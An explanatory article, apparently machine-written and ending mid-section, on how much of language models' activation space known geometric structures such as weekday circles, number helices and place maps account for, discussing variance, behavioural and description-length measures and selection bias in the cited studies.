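# How Much of a Frontier Model's Representation Space Do Known Geometric Structures Capture?

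## What are the known geometric structures inside language models?

A large language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For some concepts, these points form recognisable shapes. The days of the week lie around a circle, whole numbers wind along a helix, and place names form a rough map of the world. Nobody knows how typical such shapes are. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (Atticus Geiger and colleagues, May 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the evidence for curved structure as "abundant and undeniable". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports finding the weekday circle with a partly automated search, but could not explain why the search found so few other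 interpretable shapes. Both statements may be true, because even a large number of known examples doesn't show what fraction of the representation space they cover.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, and each layer of the network revises that vector in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and activation space is the space of all such vectors. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined Llama-2 models whose activation spaces have between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions.

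Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

where a comes from the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector on its own. The running sum is the residual stream. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes it as a channel that carries all of a transformer's working memory, since every component reads from it and adds its own output back. Most searches for geometric structure therefore look there.

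A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is a weekday" or "which weekday it is". Engels and colleagues define it as a function that maps each input in some subset to a vector, and the feature is active only on that subset. For instance, a feature that maps number tokens to their values is active only on numbers.

The most influential account of how features combine is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form an activation x is a weighted sum of fixed directions,

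x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction belonging to one feature and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. The sum is sparse, meaning that almost all the strengths are zero at any one time. Engels and colleagues point out that this formula makes two claims at once: every feature lies along a single line, and activations are sparse sums of features. They dispute only the claim about single lines.

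A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, which seems far too few for all the features a language model must distinguish. Superposition is a proposed solution in which the model stores many more than d features along nearly perpendicular directions, meaning that the dot product of any two unit-length feature directions stays below some small number δ. The overlap causes interference, but sparsity keeps it tolerable because two overlapping features are seldom active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats superposition as a hypothesis that follows from linear representation and still needs a formal account.

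The standard tool for taking such a sum apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. Given an activation x, the SAE computes a list of strengths f, with all negative values set to zero, and then a reconstruction Df, where the columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions. Training minimises

‖x − Df‖² + λ · (number of non-zero strengths)

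so that the reconstruction is accurate and uses few directions at a time. (In practice a smoother penalty replaces the count.) The number λ sets the price of each extra direction.

These dictionaries can be very large and still incomplete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE that had found 13 million features in a Claude model. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. His estimate is informal, but it suggests how small a list of seven or eight shapes may be compared with everything the model represents.

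### Dimension, curvature and continuity

Writers often conflate three largely independent questions about these shapes: how many directions a feature needs, whether its values lie on a flat or a curved set, and whether anything lies between those values.

A multidimensional feature needs two or more directions, but it must also be more than a combination of simpler features, or any two unrelated one-dimensional features would count as a two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds, with one direction per breed. A circle of weekdays cannot be split in either way. Its points satisfy x² + y²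 = 1 for any perpendicular axes through its center, so one coordinate always determines the other up to its sign, and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven days. Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is instead of classifying it as reducible or not.

Their amended hypothesis keeps the sparse sum but lets each term have several dimensions. A small matrix replaces each direction v, and a short vector replaces each strength f. The nearly perpendicular objects are then subspaces, such as planes, rather than single directions.

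Confusingly, "dimension" can also mean the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a shape. The weekday circle spans two directions, but the angle alone is enough to say where on it a point lies, so mathematicians call it a one-dimensional manifold. In interpretability research, a feature manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved set of points that represent the values of one concept. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example where the two numbers differ more. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters since the last line break is represented along a one-dimensional curve that twists through about six directions. The researchers see this as a compromise between using a separate direction for every count, which would take up too much of the space, and using a single direction, which would make the counts too hard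 to tell apart.

Curvature is easiest to see on the circle itself. If u and v are two perpendicular unit directions, r is the radius and c the centre, the point at angle θ is

c + r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v

Every such point lies in the plane through c that u and v span, and a linear operation can recover cos θ and sin θ from an activation. Because the circle is curved, a straight line between two points on it leaves the circle. With seven evenly spaced days, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday lies at about 90 per cent of the radius. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies at about 22 per cent, close to the centre, where the angle is a poor indicator of the day.

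Whether a circle counts as "linear" depends on which part of the hypothesis the word describes. In his note for Anthropic, Olah conceded that an earlier definition had confused being one-dimensional with behaving linearly. He reserved "linear" for the behaviour, meaning that features combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. A circle can meet both conditions. The weekday component of an activation adds to whatever else is there, and a stronger weekday signal moves the point outward along a ray from zero, while a change of day changes the angle. Together, the rays form a cone. This fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that the largest direction of variation in their weekday, month and year clusters was an intensity that widened or narrowed the circle. Their title uses "linear" to mean one-dimensional. They regard the circles as non-linear because each occupies a subspace of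 more than one dimension, though they also regard them as linear in the sense that this subspace is itself linear and low-dimensional.

The distinction affects how strongly a circular feature counts against linear representation. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition and scaling would put the field "back to the drawing board". The shapes found so far are mostly evidence that features can be multidimensional, not that addition and scaling fail. Goodfire defines linearity more narrowly, with each concept having one direction and the distance along it giving the concept's intensity, but acknowledges that other principled definitions permit curved geometry.

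A quantity can be read out linearly even when its representation is curved. Researchers often test for information with a linear probe, a regression that predicts a quantity from activations, and report R², the share of the quantity's variation that the predictions explain. Gurnee and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.985 for character count, although the activations follow a twisting curve. Similarly, height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase, even though the steps don't lie on a straight line.

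The average representations of the seven weekdays form the corners of a heptagon, and a smooth circle through them is an interpolation. To test whether the representation is continuous, Olah proposed checking whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B, using phrases such as "very late on Monday", and found that the points shifted towards the neighbouring day.

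Discrete and continuous descriptions can also fit the same object. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to find ten dictionary features for character count, each active over a range of counts such as 35 to 55. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their weighted sums trace the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Whether to call this a family of ten features or a single curved feature is partly a matter of convenience.

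### The reported shapes

The last two papers on the usual list are both from 2024. Park, Choe and colleagues studied categories such as "mammal" and "bird" (*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*). Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data whose hidden structure they knew in advance (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*).

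| Shape | What it represents | Reported by | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Weekdays and months | Engels and colleagues | GPT-2-small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Helix | Whole numbers from 0 to 99 | Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Curve of years | Years of the 20th century | Engels and colleagues | GPT-2-small |
| Flat maps | Places in the world, the United States and New York City | Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B |
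| Simplices and perpendicular hierarchies | Categories of nouns and verbs | Park and colleagues | Gemma-2B, LLaMA-3-8B |
| Fractal inside a triangle | Beliefs about a hidden state | Shai and colleagues | Small transformer trained on synthetic data |
| Rippled curve | Characters since the last line break | Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models in the table are one toy network and open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, and none of them is among today's strongest systems. The researchers usually started with a concept or task they had chosen. In several cases, they also changed a model's output by moving an activation to another point on the shape.

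Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles in SAE dictionaries for GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, they saw the circles on calendar-arithmetic prompts by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. GPT-2-small also represents the years of the 20th century in order around a circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a as a helix, a linear combination of a and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives one straight line and four circles, or nine functions in total. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 separates odd from even. In GPT-J, the activations jump along their main direction of variation at 100, where three-digit numbers begin, so the fit covers only 0 to 99. Goodfire's later *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026)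 describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also operates on circular representations of numbers.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the 70B model, the probe reached an R² of 0.911 on places it had not seen. A non-linear probe reached 0.926, which suggests that little of the information requires a non-linear readout. For places in New York City, the linear probe reached only 0.359. The same method predicted the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.835. However, a probe could produce a map by combining separate features such as "in France" and "in Peru", even if the model contained no coordinates. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its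 true location than its own predicted location was. Withholding the countries raised this share from 0.071 to 0.164, while guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to get a withheld country's relative position right and its absolute position wrong, and they regard this as weak evidence that the model represents actual coordinates. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also finds evidence of time and place information in the embeddings that models output, without access to their internal layers.

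The category shapes are in a different space from the others. Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors (one per vocabulary token) that a model uses to score possible next tokens, and explicitly excluded the internal layers. They estimated one vector for each of 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. The vectors for sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird", as expected if making "animal" more likely doesn't change the relative odds of mammals and birds.

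Some of this geometry would appear even in random vectors. Any four points outside a common plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. However, when Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors as a control, held-out words no longer lined up with their category. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but explain it more simply. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear together in text. Assuming that this tendency is positive and falls steadily with distance in the tree, they prove that the leading principal components separate broad branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They confirm the pattern in word2vec, a much older method that learns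 word vectors from co-occurrence alone, and then find it in Gemma 2B. The geometry therefore need not come from a mechanism in the model specific to hierarchies.

Belief-state geometry has the strongest theoretical basis of the known structures but the least evidence from natural data. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each state. After seeing a symbol, it updates the row of probabilities η to ηT/(ηT1), where T is the transition matrix for that symbol and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle, and the points that this rule can reach form a fractal. Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations reproduced the fractal.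 When they shuffled the labels, the pattern collapsed to the centre. For a second process, with 36 distinct belief states, the geometry became visible only when they concatenated the activations of all layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* reports a different fractal in the intermediate activations of transformers trained on the three-state process, so the shape depends on which activations are examined, even in toy networks.

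Gurnee and colleagues measured the character-count curve on ordinary prose rewrapped to fixed line widths. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the activations of all tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. Averaging removes everything else the tokens encode, such as meaning and grammar, so the 95 per cent is a share of the variance between character counts, not of the variance in the whole residual stream.

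## What would it mean to capture a share of the representation space?

Any figure for how much the known shapes cover depends on its denominator, as does the 95 per cent reported for the character-count curve. There are at least four reasonable denominators, and for a single circle they can give answers that differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### Four denominators

The most intuitive measure is a count:

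share of concepts = concepts with a known shape / all concepts the model represents

Nobody knows the denominator, the total number of concepts the model represents, and it may not have a definite value. Researchers can estimate it by counting the directions in an SAE's dictionary, but a larger dictionary tends to divide the same features more finely (feature splitting). *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) illustrates this with two properties, A and B, that sometimes occur together. An SAE can store one direction for each and add them when both are present, or it can store three directions, for A alone, B alone and both together. The reconstructions are identical, but the three-direction version has fewer active directions on average, so a training objective that rewards sparsity favours it. The count of "concepts" then rises from two to three although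 the model is the same. The numerator is also ambiguous, because the weekday circle could count as one concept or seven.

Measuring variance avoids having to count concepts. For a set of tokens from ordinary text,

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and μ is the mean activation. A description that always returns the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this formula to evaluate SAEs on web text. A high score for a whole SAE doesn't carry over to the features that people have interpreted. In an experiment from *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), an SAE explained 99.7 per cent of the variance at one token position in a name-prediction task, while the fifteen features interpreted as carrying name information explained 30.7 per cent.

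A narrower version asks how well a shape describes the examples of its own concept. If cₖ is the centroid for value k (the average activation for "Monday", say), ĉₖ is the nearest point on the fitted shape and c̄ is the mean of the centroids, then

R² = 1 − Σ‖cₖ − ĉₖ‖² / Σ‖cₖ − c̄‖²

The same calculation works on individual examples instead of centroids, though the result is usually much lower. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports a group of directions in a vision model that represents the orientation of curves. Three periodic components account for 89 per cent of the variance inside that group. The figure leaves out everything else the network represents.

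The R² of a linear probe has a different denominator, the variation in the label, so a probe can reach an R² near 1 by reading a direction that carries a tiny part of the activation variance.

The last of the four denominators is behaviour. The usual measure is loss recovered, which *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, defines as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal next-token prediction loss (cross-entropy), H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. To apply this measure to geometry, a researcher would keep only the part of each activation that lies on known shapes and use it as the reconstruction when computing H*.

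Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes this objection and reports a score of 98.2 per cent for its own 16-million-feature SAE only "for completeness". In a hypothetical example, if the normal loss is 3.0 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4, then the loss recovered is 95 per cent. But perplexity, the exponential of the loss, has risen from about 20 to about 30, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens instead of 20. Using the mean activation as the baseline would be a stricter test.

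### One circle measured three ways

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any model. Let T be the average squared deviation of activations from their mean across all tokens. Shape i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. On those tokens the average squared deviation is Tᵢ, and the shape accounts for a fraction sᵢ of it. The shape's share of the total is then

pᵢ · sᵢ · (Tᵢ / T)

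If a shape is active on tokens whose activations are typical in size, Tᵢ / T is about 1 and its share is pᵢ · sᵢ. If the parts of the activation are also orthogonal, their squared lengths add, and so do the shares of different shapes. When shapes overlap, adding their shares can count the same variance twice, so a joint fit is needed.

Suppose that a weekday circle is active on one token in a thousand (p = 0.001) and holds 2 per cent of the squared deviation on those tokens (s = 0.02). Its share of the total is 0.00002, or 0.002 per cent. A thousand such shapes would account for about 2 per cent, because an average token would have one active shape, which explains 2 per cent of that token's squared deviation. Reaching half the variance would take 25,000 shapes. The total therefore depends more on how many shapes are active at once and how large each one is than on how many have been catalogued.

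The same circle can explain most of the variance among centroids even if it explains little of the variance among individual tokens. Suppose a weekday token has an average squared deviation of 100 units, of which the circle accounts for 2, and the other 98 vary independently from sentence to sentence. Averaging 1,000 sentences for each day divides those 98 units by 1,000, which leaves about 0.1. The circle's 2 units remain, because "Monday" has the same position on the circle in every sentence. The circle therefore explains about 95 per cent of the variance among the seven centroids.

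With only ten sentences per day, nearly 10 units of unrelated variation would remain, and the circle's share would fall below a fifth. A researcher can therefore raise the percentage by collecting more sentences, so averaging is useful for detecting a faint shape but not for judging its size. All the percentages in this example correctly describe the same circle: 95 per cent of the variance between centroids, 2 per cent of the squared deviation on weekday tokens and 0.002 per cent of the variance on all text.

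### Outlier dimensions

The illustration assumed that variance is spread fairly evenly among the things a model represents. In many models it is not. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran sentences through 25 models and recorded the residual stream at chosen words. They then used PCA to count how many axes they needed to reach a given share of the variance. These are their results for English in the middle layer of five models:

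| Model | Dimensions | Axes for 50% of variance | Axes for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |

The cause appears to be a few coordinates with very large values. The largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in the Llama model stay around 30 to 40. In the middle layer of the Qwen model, a single axis would therefore explain at least 90 per cent of the variance. A perfect account of the other 1,535 axes, including every weekday circle, number helix and map, would explain at most 10 per cent.

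The problem also varies with depth. GPT-2-XL needs 914 axes to reach 90 per cent in its final layer. Models in the same family can differ too. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found no such concentration at any layer he measured in Pythia-70m and attributed this to the architecture, but Li and Subramani found extreme concentration in the much larger Pythia-6.9B. Neither study includes a frontier model.

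Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem of outlier directions, since PCA already does that. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance changes the denominator again and gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. It seems safer to report the share both with and without the outlier directions.

### Variance and importance

Even without outliers, the directions along which activations vary most need not be the ones the model depends on most. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a preprint from a company that works on model compression, tested this in the middle blocks of GPT-2. He kept only the leading principal components and measured perplexity. With all 768 dimensions, perplexity was 47. With eight, which hold about 95 per cent of the variance, it was 3,441. Even 256 dimensions, with about 99.9 per cent of the variance, gave a perplexity of 145. Salfati's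 summary is that

importance = variance × sensitivity

where sensitivity is how much the output changes when an activation moves along a given direction. PCA measures only the variance.

Quemy tested sensitivity directly. In the final layer of GPT-2-small, two directions carry 90 per cent of the variance, yet removing the variation along them, while keeping their average values, cost almost nothing. He then pushed activations by equal distances along different directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Eight leading variance directions moved them by 0.12 nats on average, and eight random directions by 0.56. The eight directions to which the output is most sensitive moved them by 6.0. (Quemy found these with the Fisher metric, which estimates how much a small change in an activation alters the model's predictions.)

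GPT-2 is an extreme case because its variance is so concentrated. Quemy found that variance and function roughly agree in the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When he kept 32 directions in the Pythia model, perplexity was 276 if he chose them by variance and 285 if he chose them by their effect on the output scores. Low variance therefore does not by itself indicate importance.

In all six of Quemy's models, which have up to 7 billion parameters, keeping perplexity within 5 per cent of normal required 70 to 90 per cent of the dimensions. He fitted and tested these models on Wikipedia text. A single behaviour can require far fewer dimensions. In the middle layer of GPT-2-small, six coordinates were enough to predict the model's uncertainty about the next token with an R² of 0.72. A few shapes could therefore account for much of one behaviour but hardly any of next-token prediction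 in general, so defining the fourth denominator requires naming a behaviour as well as giving a formula.

In describing its paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic reports a set of patterns in Claude that are smaller in magnitude than other representations but causally mediate its performance on some reasoning tasks. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". A variance measure would give these patterns a low score, and a measure of average loss on ordinary text might too.

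### Flat subspaces and description length

A high R² can also result from using too many dimensions. Any seven points lie in some flat subspace of six dimensions or fewer, so PCA with six components will explain 100 per cent of the variance among seven weekday centroids, whatever their arrangement. Adding curves doesn't help, because enough sines and cosines can fit anything. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved whenever they gave their method more directions, and concluded that reconstruction alone could not rank the alternatives.

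Description length addresses this by putting a price on each extra direction. It is the number of bits needed to state a description and then to state the data given that description. For a dictionary of D directions with L₀ of them active on a token, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper limit on the bits per token:

L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

Each active direction needs B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits to identify it among the SAE's D directions. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 directions, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Encoding all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat favours the SAE because it reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance.

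Extreme sparsity doesn't win either. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token sequence would need only one active entry, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the identifying bits by the 7 bits of strength. Their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 and leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

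The same accounting shows when a circle is a better description than seven separate directions. Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions places every moment of the week on a circle, each stored number takes 7 bits, and we measure positions from the circle's centre.

| Description | Bits to define it, once | Bits per weekday token |
|---|---|---|
| Circle: two axes, then one angle | 57,344 | 7 |
| Seven day directions, two active at a time | 200,704 | 19.6 |

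A point between Monday and Tuesday needs both days' directions, and each takes 7 bits for its strength plus log₂ 7, or about 2.8, to identify the day. If the strength of the weekday signal also varies, the circle needs a radius as well as an angle, for a total of 14 bits. A flat six-dimensional subspace would need six numbers, or 42 bits. All these descriptions can fit the points almost perfectly, so their R² values barely differ, but their lengths differ considerably.

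The circle's advantage in description length nearly disappears if activations lie only at the seven days and never between them. Either description then takes about 2.8 bits to identify the day, and the circle saves only the bits needed to define five extra directions, which are defined only once. Spread over a million weekday tokens, that saving is about 0.14 bits per token.

Real activations don't lie exactly on any shape, and a model has many shapes active at once. Fel and colleagues therefore add up the bits needed to identify which groups of directions are active, give the coordinates within each group, record the remaining error, and define the dictionary. They spread the dictionary's bits over all the tokens. Grouping directions saves bits on identification. Picking 10 active groups out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas picking 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239.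 Grouping can therefore shorten the total description even when some coordinates in a group are of little use. In the vision model they studied, groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

Such comparisons depend on how much error is acceptable, since a looser standard permits a shorter description. Fel and colleagues chose their standard by degrading a vision model's activations until its performance suffered. Image classification was almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation required an R² of about 0.9. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow a limit on either reconstruction error or the change in the model's prediction loss. For a language model, limiting the change in prediction loss seems better, because a description could meet a limit on reconstruction error while omitting low-variance directions that the output may depend on.

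## Were the known examples picked because they work?

Researchers can measure how well a shape fits a concept only after choosing the concept. They chose most of the famous examples because they already knew what shape to look for: the week repeats, years run in order, and cities have positions on a map. The known shapes are therefore a selected sample, though that doesn't make any of them wrong. How much the selection matters depends on how researchers produce the pictures and which controls they run.

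### The usual recipe

Most demonstrations follow some version of a five-step recipe, and every step makes a clean picture more likely.

Researchers begin with a concept whose values have a familiar arrangement. A circle of weekdays is convincing because everyone knows the order of the days. Nobody has a comparable arrangement in mind for sarcasm or legal liability, so it would be hard to tell whether a plot of either was right, and such concepts are rarely among the known examples.

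Researchers then write template sentences that differ only in the value, such as "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is on Tuesday". Since the rest of the sentence is constant, the weekday accounts for most of the variation among the activations. In ordinary text, sentences that mention a weekday also differ in topic, tense and tone, so the weekday may account for only a few per cent of the variation.

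The researcher then averages the activations for each value. In the worked weekday example, this step alone raised the circle's share of the variance from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent. Averaging can also hide separate groups of activations. "May" is a month in some sentences and a verb in others, so its average over ordinary text could fall between two groups, where there are no activations.

The fourth step is PCA on the averages. Seven averages span at most six dimensions, so PCA can capture little besides the concept. PCA also tends to produce an arch from any ordered series in which similarity falls steadily with distance. A smooth curve is therefore a real but modest finding, showing that neighbouring values have similar activations.

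Finally, the researcher plots the two or three components that look best, usually at the layer where they look best. In a model with 32 layers, the pairs among the first six components give 480 plots to choose from.

Not every known shape was found with this method. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering SAE directions, and Gurnee and colleagues averaged over ordinary prose instead of templates. But the method takes little work to run or repeat, and the broadest claim about feature manifolds relies on a version of it.

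### The claim that manifolds are ubiquitous

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models' representations. They chose several concepts that vary continuously, wrote a template for each, and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Ages, temperatures and weekdays formed ordered and often curved arrangements. Colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue and lightness as its dimensions. In every case they plotted, nearby points had similar meanings.

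They also tested whether the model uses these arrangements, with tasks that included naming a colour from its hexadecimal code and describing a temperature in words. They moved activations gradually from one centroid to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and found that the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the directions between centroids affect the output, but the smoothness is weak evidence that the model uses the arrangements. A transformer computes a continuous function, so any gradual change to an activation changes the output gradually. The evidence would be stronger if, on a path from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and then Wednesday became the most likely answer.

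The strongest version of the argument for ubiquity is that curved shapes are a model's default way of representing a continuous concept. Many of the things people write about vary by degree, including age, price, temperature, date and distance. When researchers test such concepts, they keep finding ordered shapes, and they find them as readily for newly tested concepts such as colour as for the famous ones. Bhalla and colleagues also found a manifold for political bias, which has no physical scale. If the famous examples had been picked because they work, we would expect more failures among the new ones. The statistics of language also give theoretical reasons to expect curves.

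That inference is reasonable for continuous concepts, but not for concepts in general. If a researcher drew 30 concepts at random from everything a model represents and found an ordered shape for each, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of the model's concepts have one. Thirty successes among concepts chosen for their continuity wouldn't support that conclusion, because they provide no evidence about concepts that had no chance of being chosen. Many features that SAEs find, such as those for particular San Francisco neighbourhoods, have no obvious scale.

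Even for the successes, Bhalla and colleagues use the word "manifold" cautiously, calling it "partly convention" and "partly hope". They apply it to curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and treat the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption. A picture of an ordered arrangement is enough for the looser meaning, but choosing between a circle, a line and a set of clusters requires comparing how well each fits the data.

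### Comparing candidate shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for making that comparison. The user states a candidate shape as a rule for how far apart any two values should be. For a circle of dates, the rule gives the straight-line distance between two points on the rim, so 31 December is close to 1 January. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations that reproduces those distances, by minimising

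Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of examples, where xᵢ is an activation, yᵢ is its label and d is the distance that the candidate shape prescribes. The fit is judged on held-out examples by a quantity called stress,

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A perfect match has a stress of 0, and a projection that put every activation on the same point would have a stress of 1. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, where S is the stress, so a higher score means a closer match.

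The seven candidate shapes were a straight line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a continuous circle, a discrete circle and a set of equidistant clusters. The prompts described three people doing something at different times and then asked a question, such as which of them had taken a bus first. Most of the work used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a repeat of the analysis used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion.

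The best-fitting shape generally suited the concept's meaning and was mostly the same across models. Dates formed a circle, and durations lay along a logarithmic line, where the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years are about equally long. However, the prompts used logarithmically spaced durations, which Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge could have produced this pattern.

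The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in a given season instead of who came first, the same dates formed separate clusters at the end of the prompt. Dates may therefore have no single shape, and a researcher's choice of template partly determines which shape appears.

Randomised labels provide a check on overfitting. The projection W has three adjustable numbers for every dimension of the activation space, so it could fit almost anything on a small training set. For one task, Tiblias and colleagues gave each example two labels, a duration and a starting date, and fitted a flat arrangement. They then repeated the fit with the labels randomised:

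| Model | −log S, real labels | −log S, randomised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.17 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B (instruction-tuned) | 2.60 | 0.52 |

If the logarithms are natural, the stress is between 0.07 and 0.11 with the real labels and about 0.6 with the randomised ones. The activations clearly contain an arrangement that tracks the labels. But the control doesn't show that the chosen shape is better than the alternatives, which often score almost as well. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of bootstrap resampling to establish clearly which shape scored best. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted best in all three models, but in the Llama model its score was 2.29 against 2.12 for the runner-up. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several equally valid geometries and select among them by context.

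A good fit also doesn't mean that a model can use the shape well. Of the five instruction-tuned models, Qwen had the best fit for the seasonal clusters, but its accuracy on the tasks was not above chance. Across the three Llama models, which did score above chance, better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51). In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding noise to the located subspaces at the first layer reduced accuracy, while adding it to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, which suggests that the located subspaces matter.

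Tiblias and colleagues report more than sixty thousand recovered manifolds, but that figure is a count of fits, and their main experiments cover only eight tasks, all about time. Their method can only rank the shapes a user proposes for a concept the user has already labelled.

### A probe that learns the curve

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes one of these choices by letting the data determine the curve. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year a song came out. Modell's probe learns the target as well. It looks for a function f of the year z and a linear readout of the activation x such that

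f(z) ≈ w · x + b

The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out the trivial solution of a constant, and the fit penalises functions that bend too sharply. Once the probe has found the most predictable function, it looks for the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then estimates the direction uₖ along which the activations encode each function. The estimated manifold is

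φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

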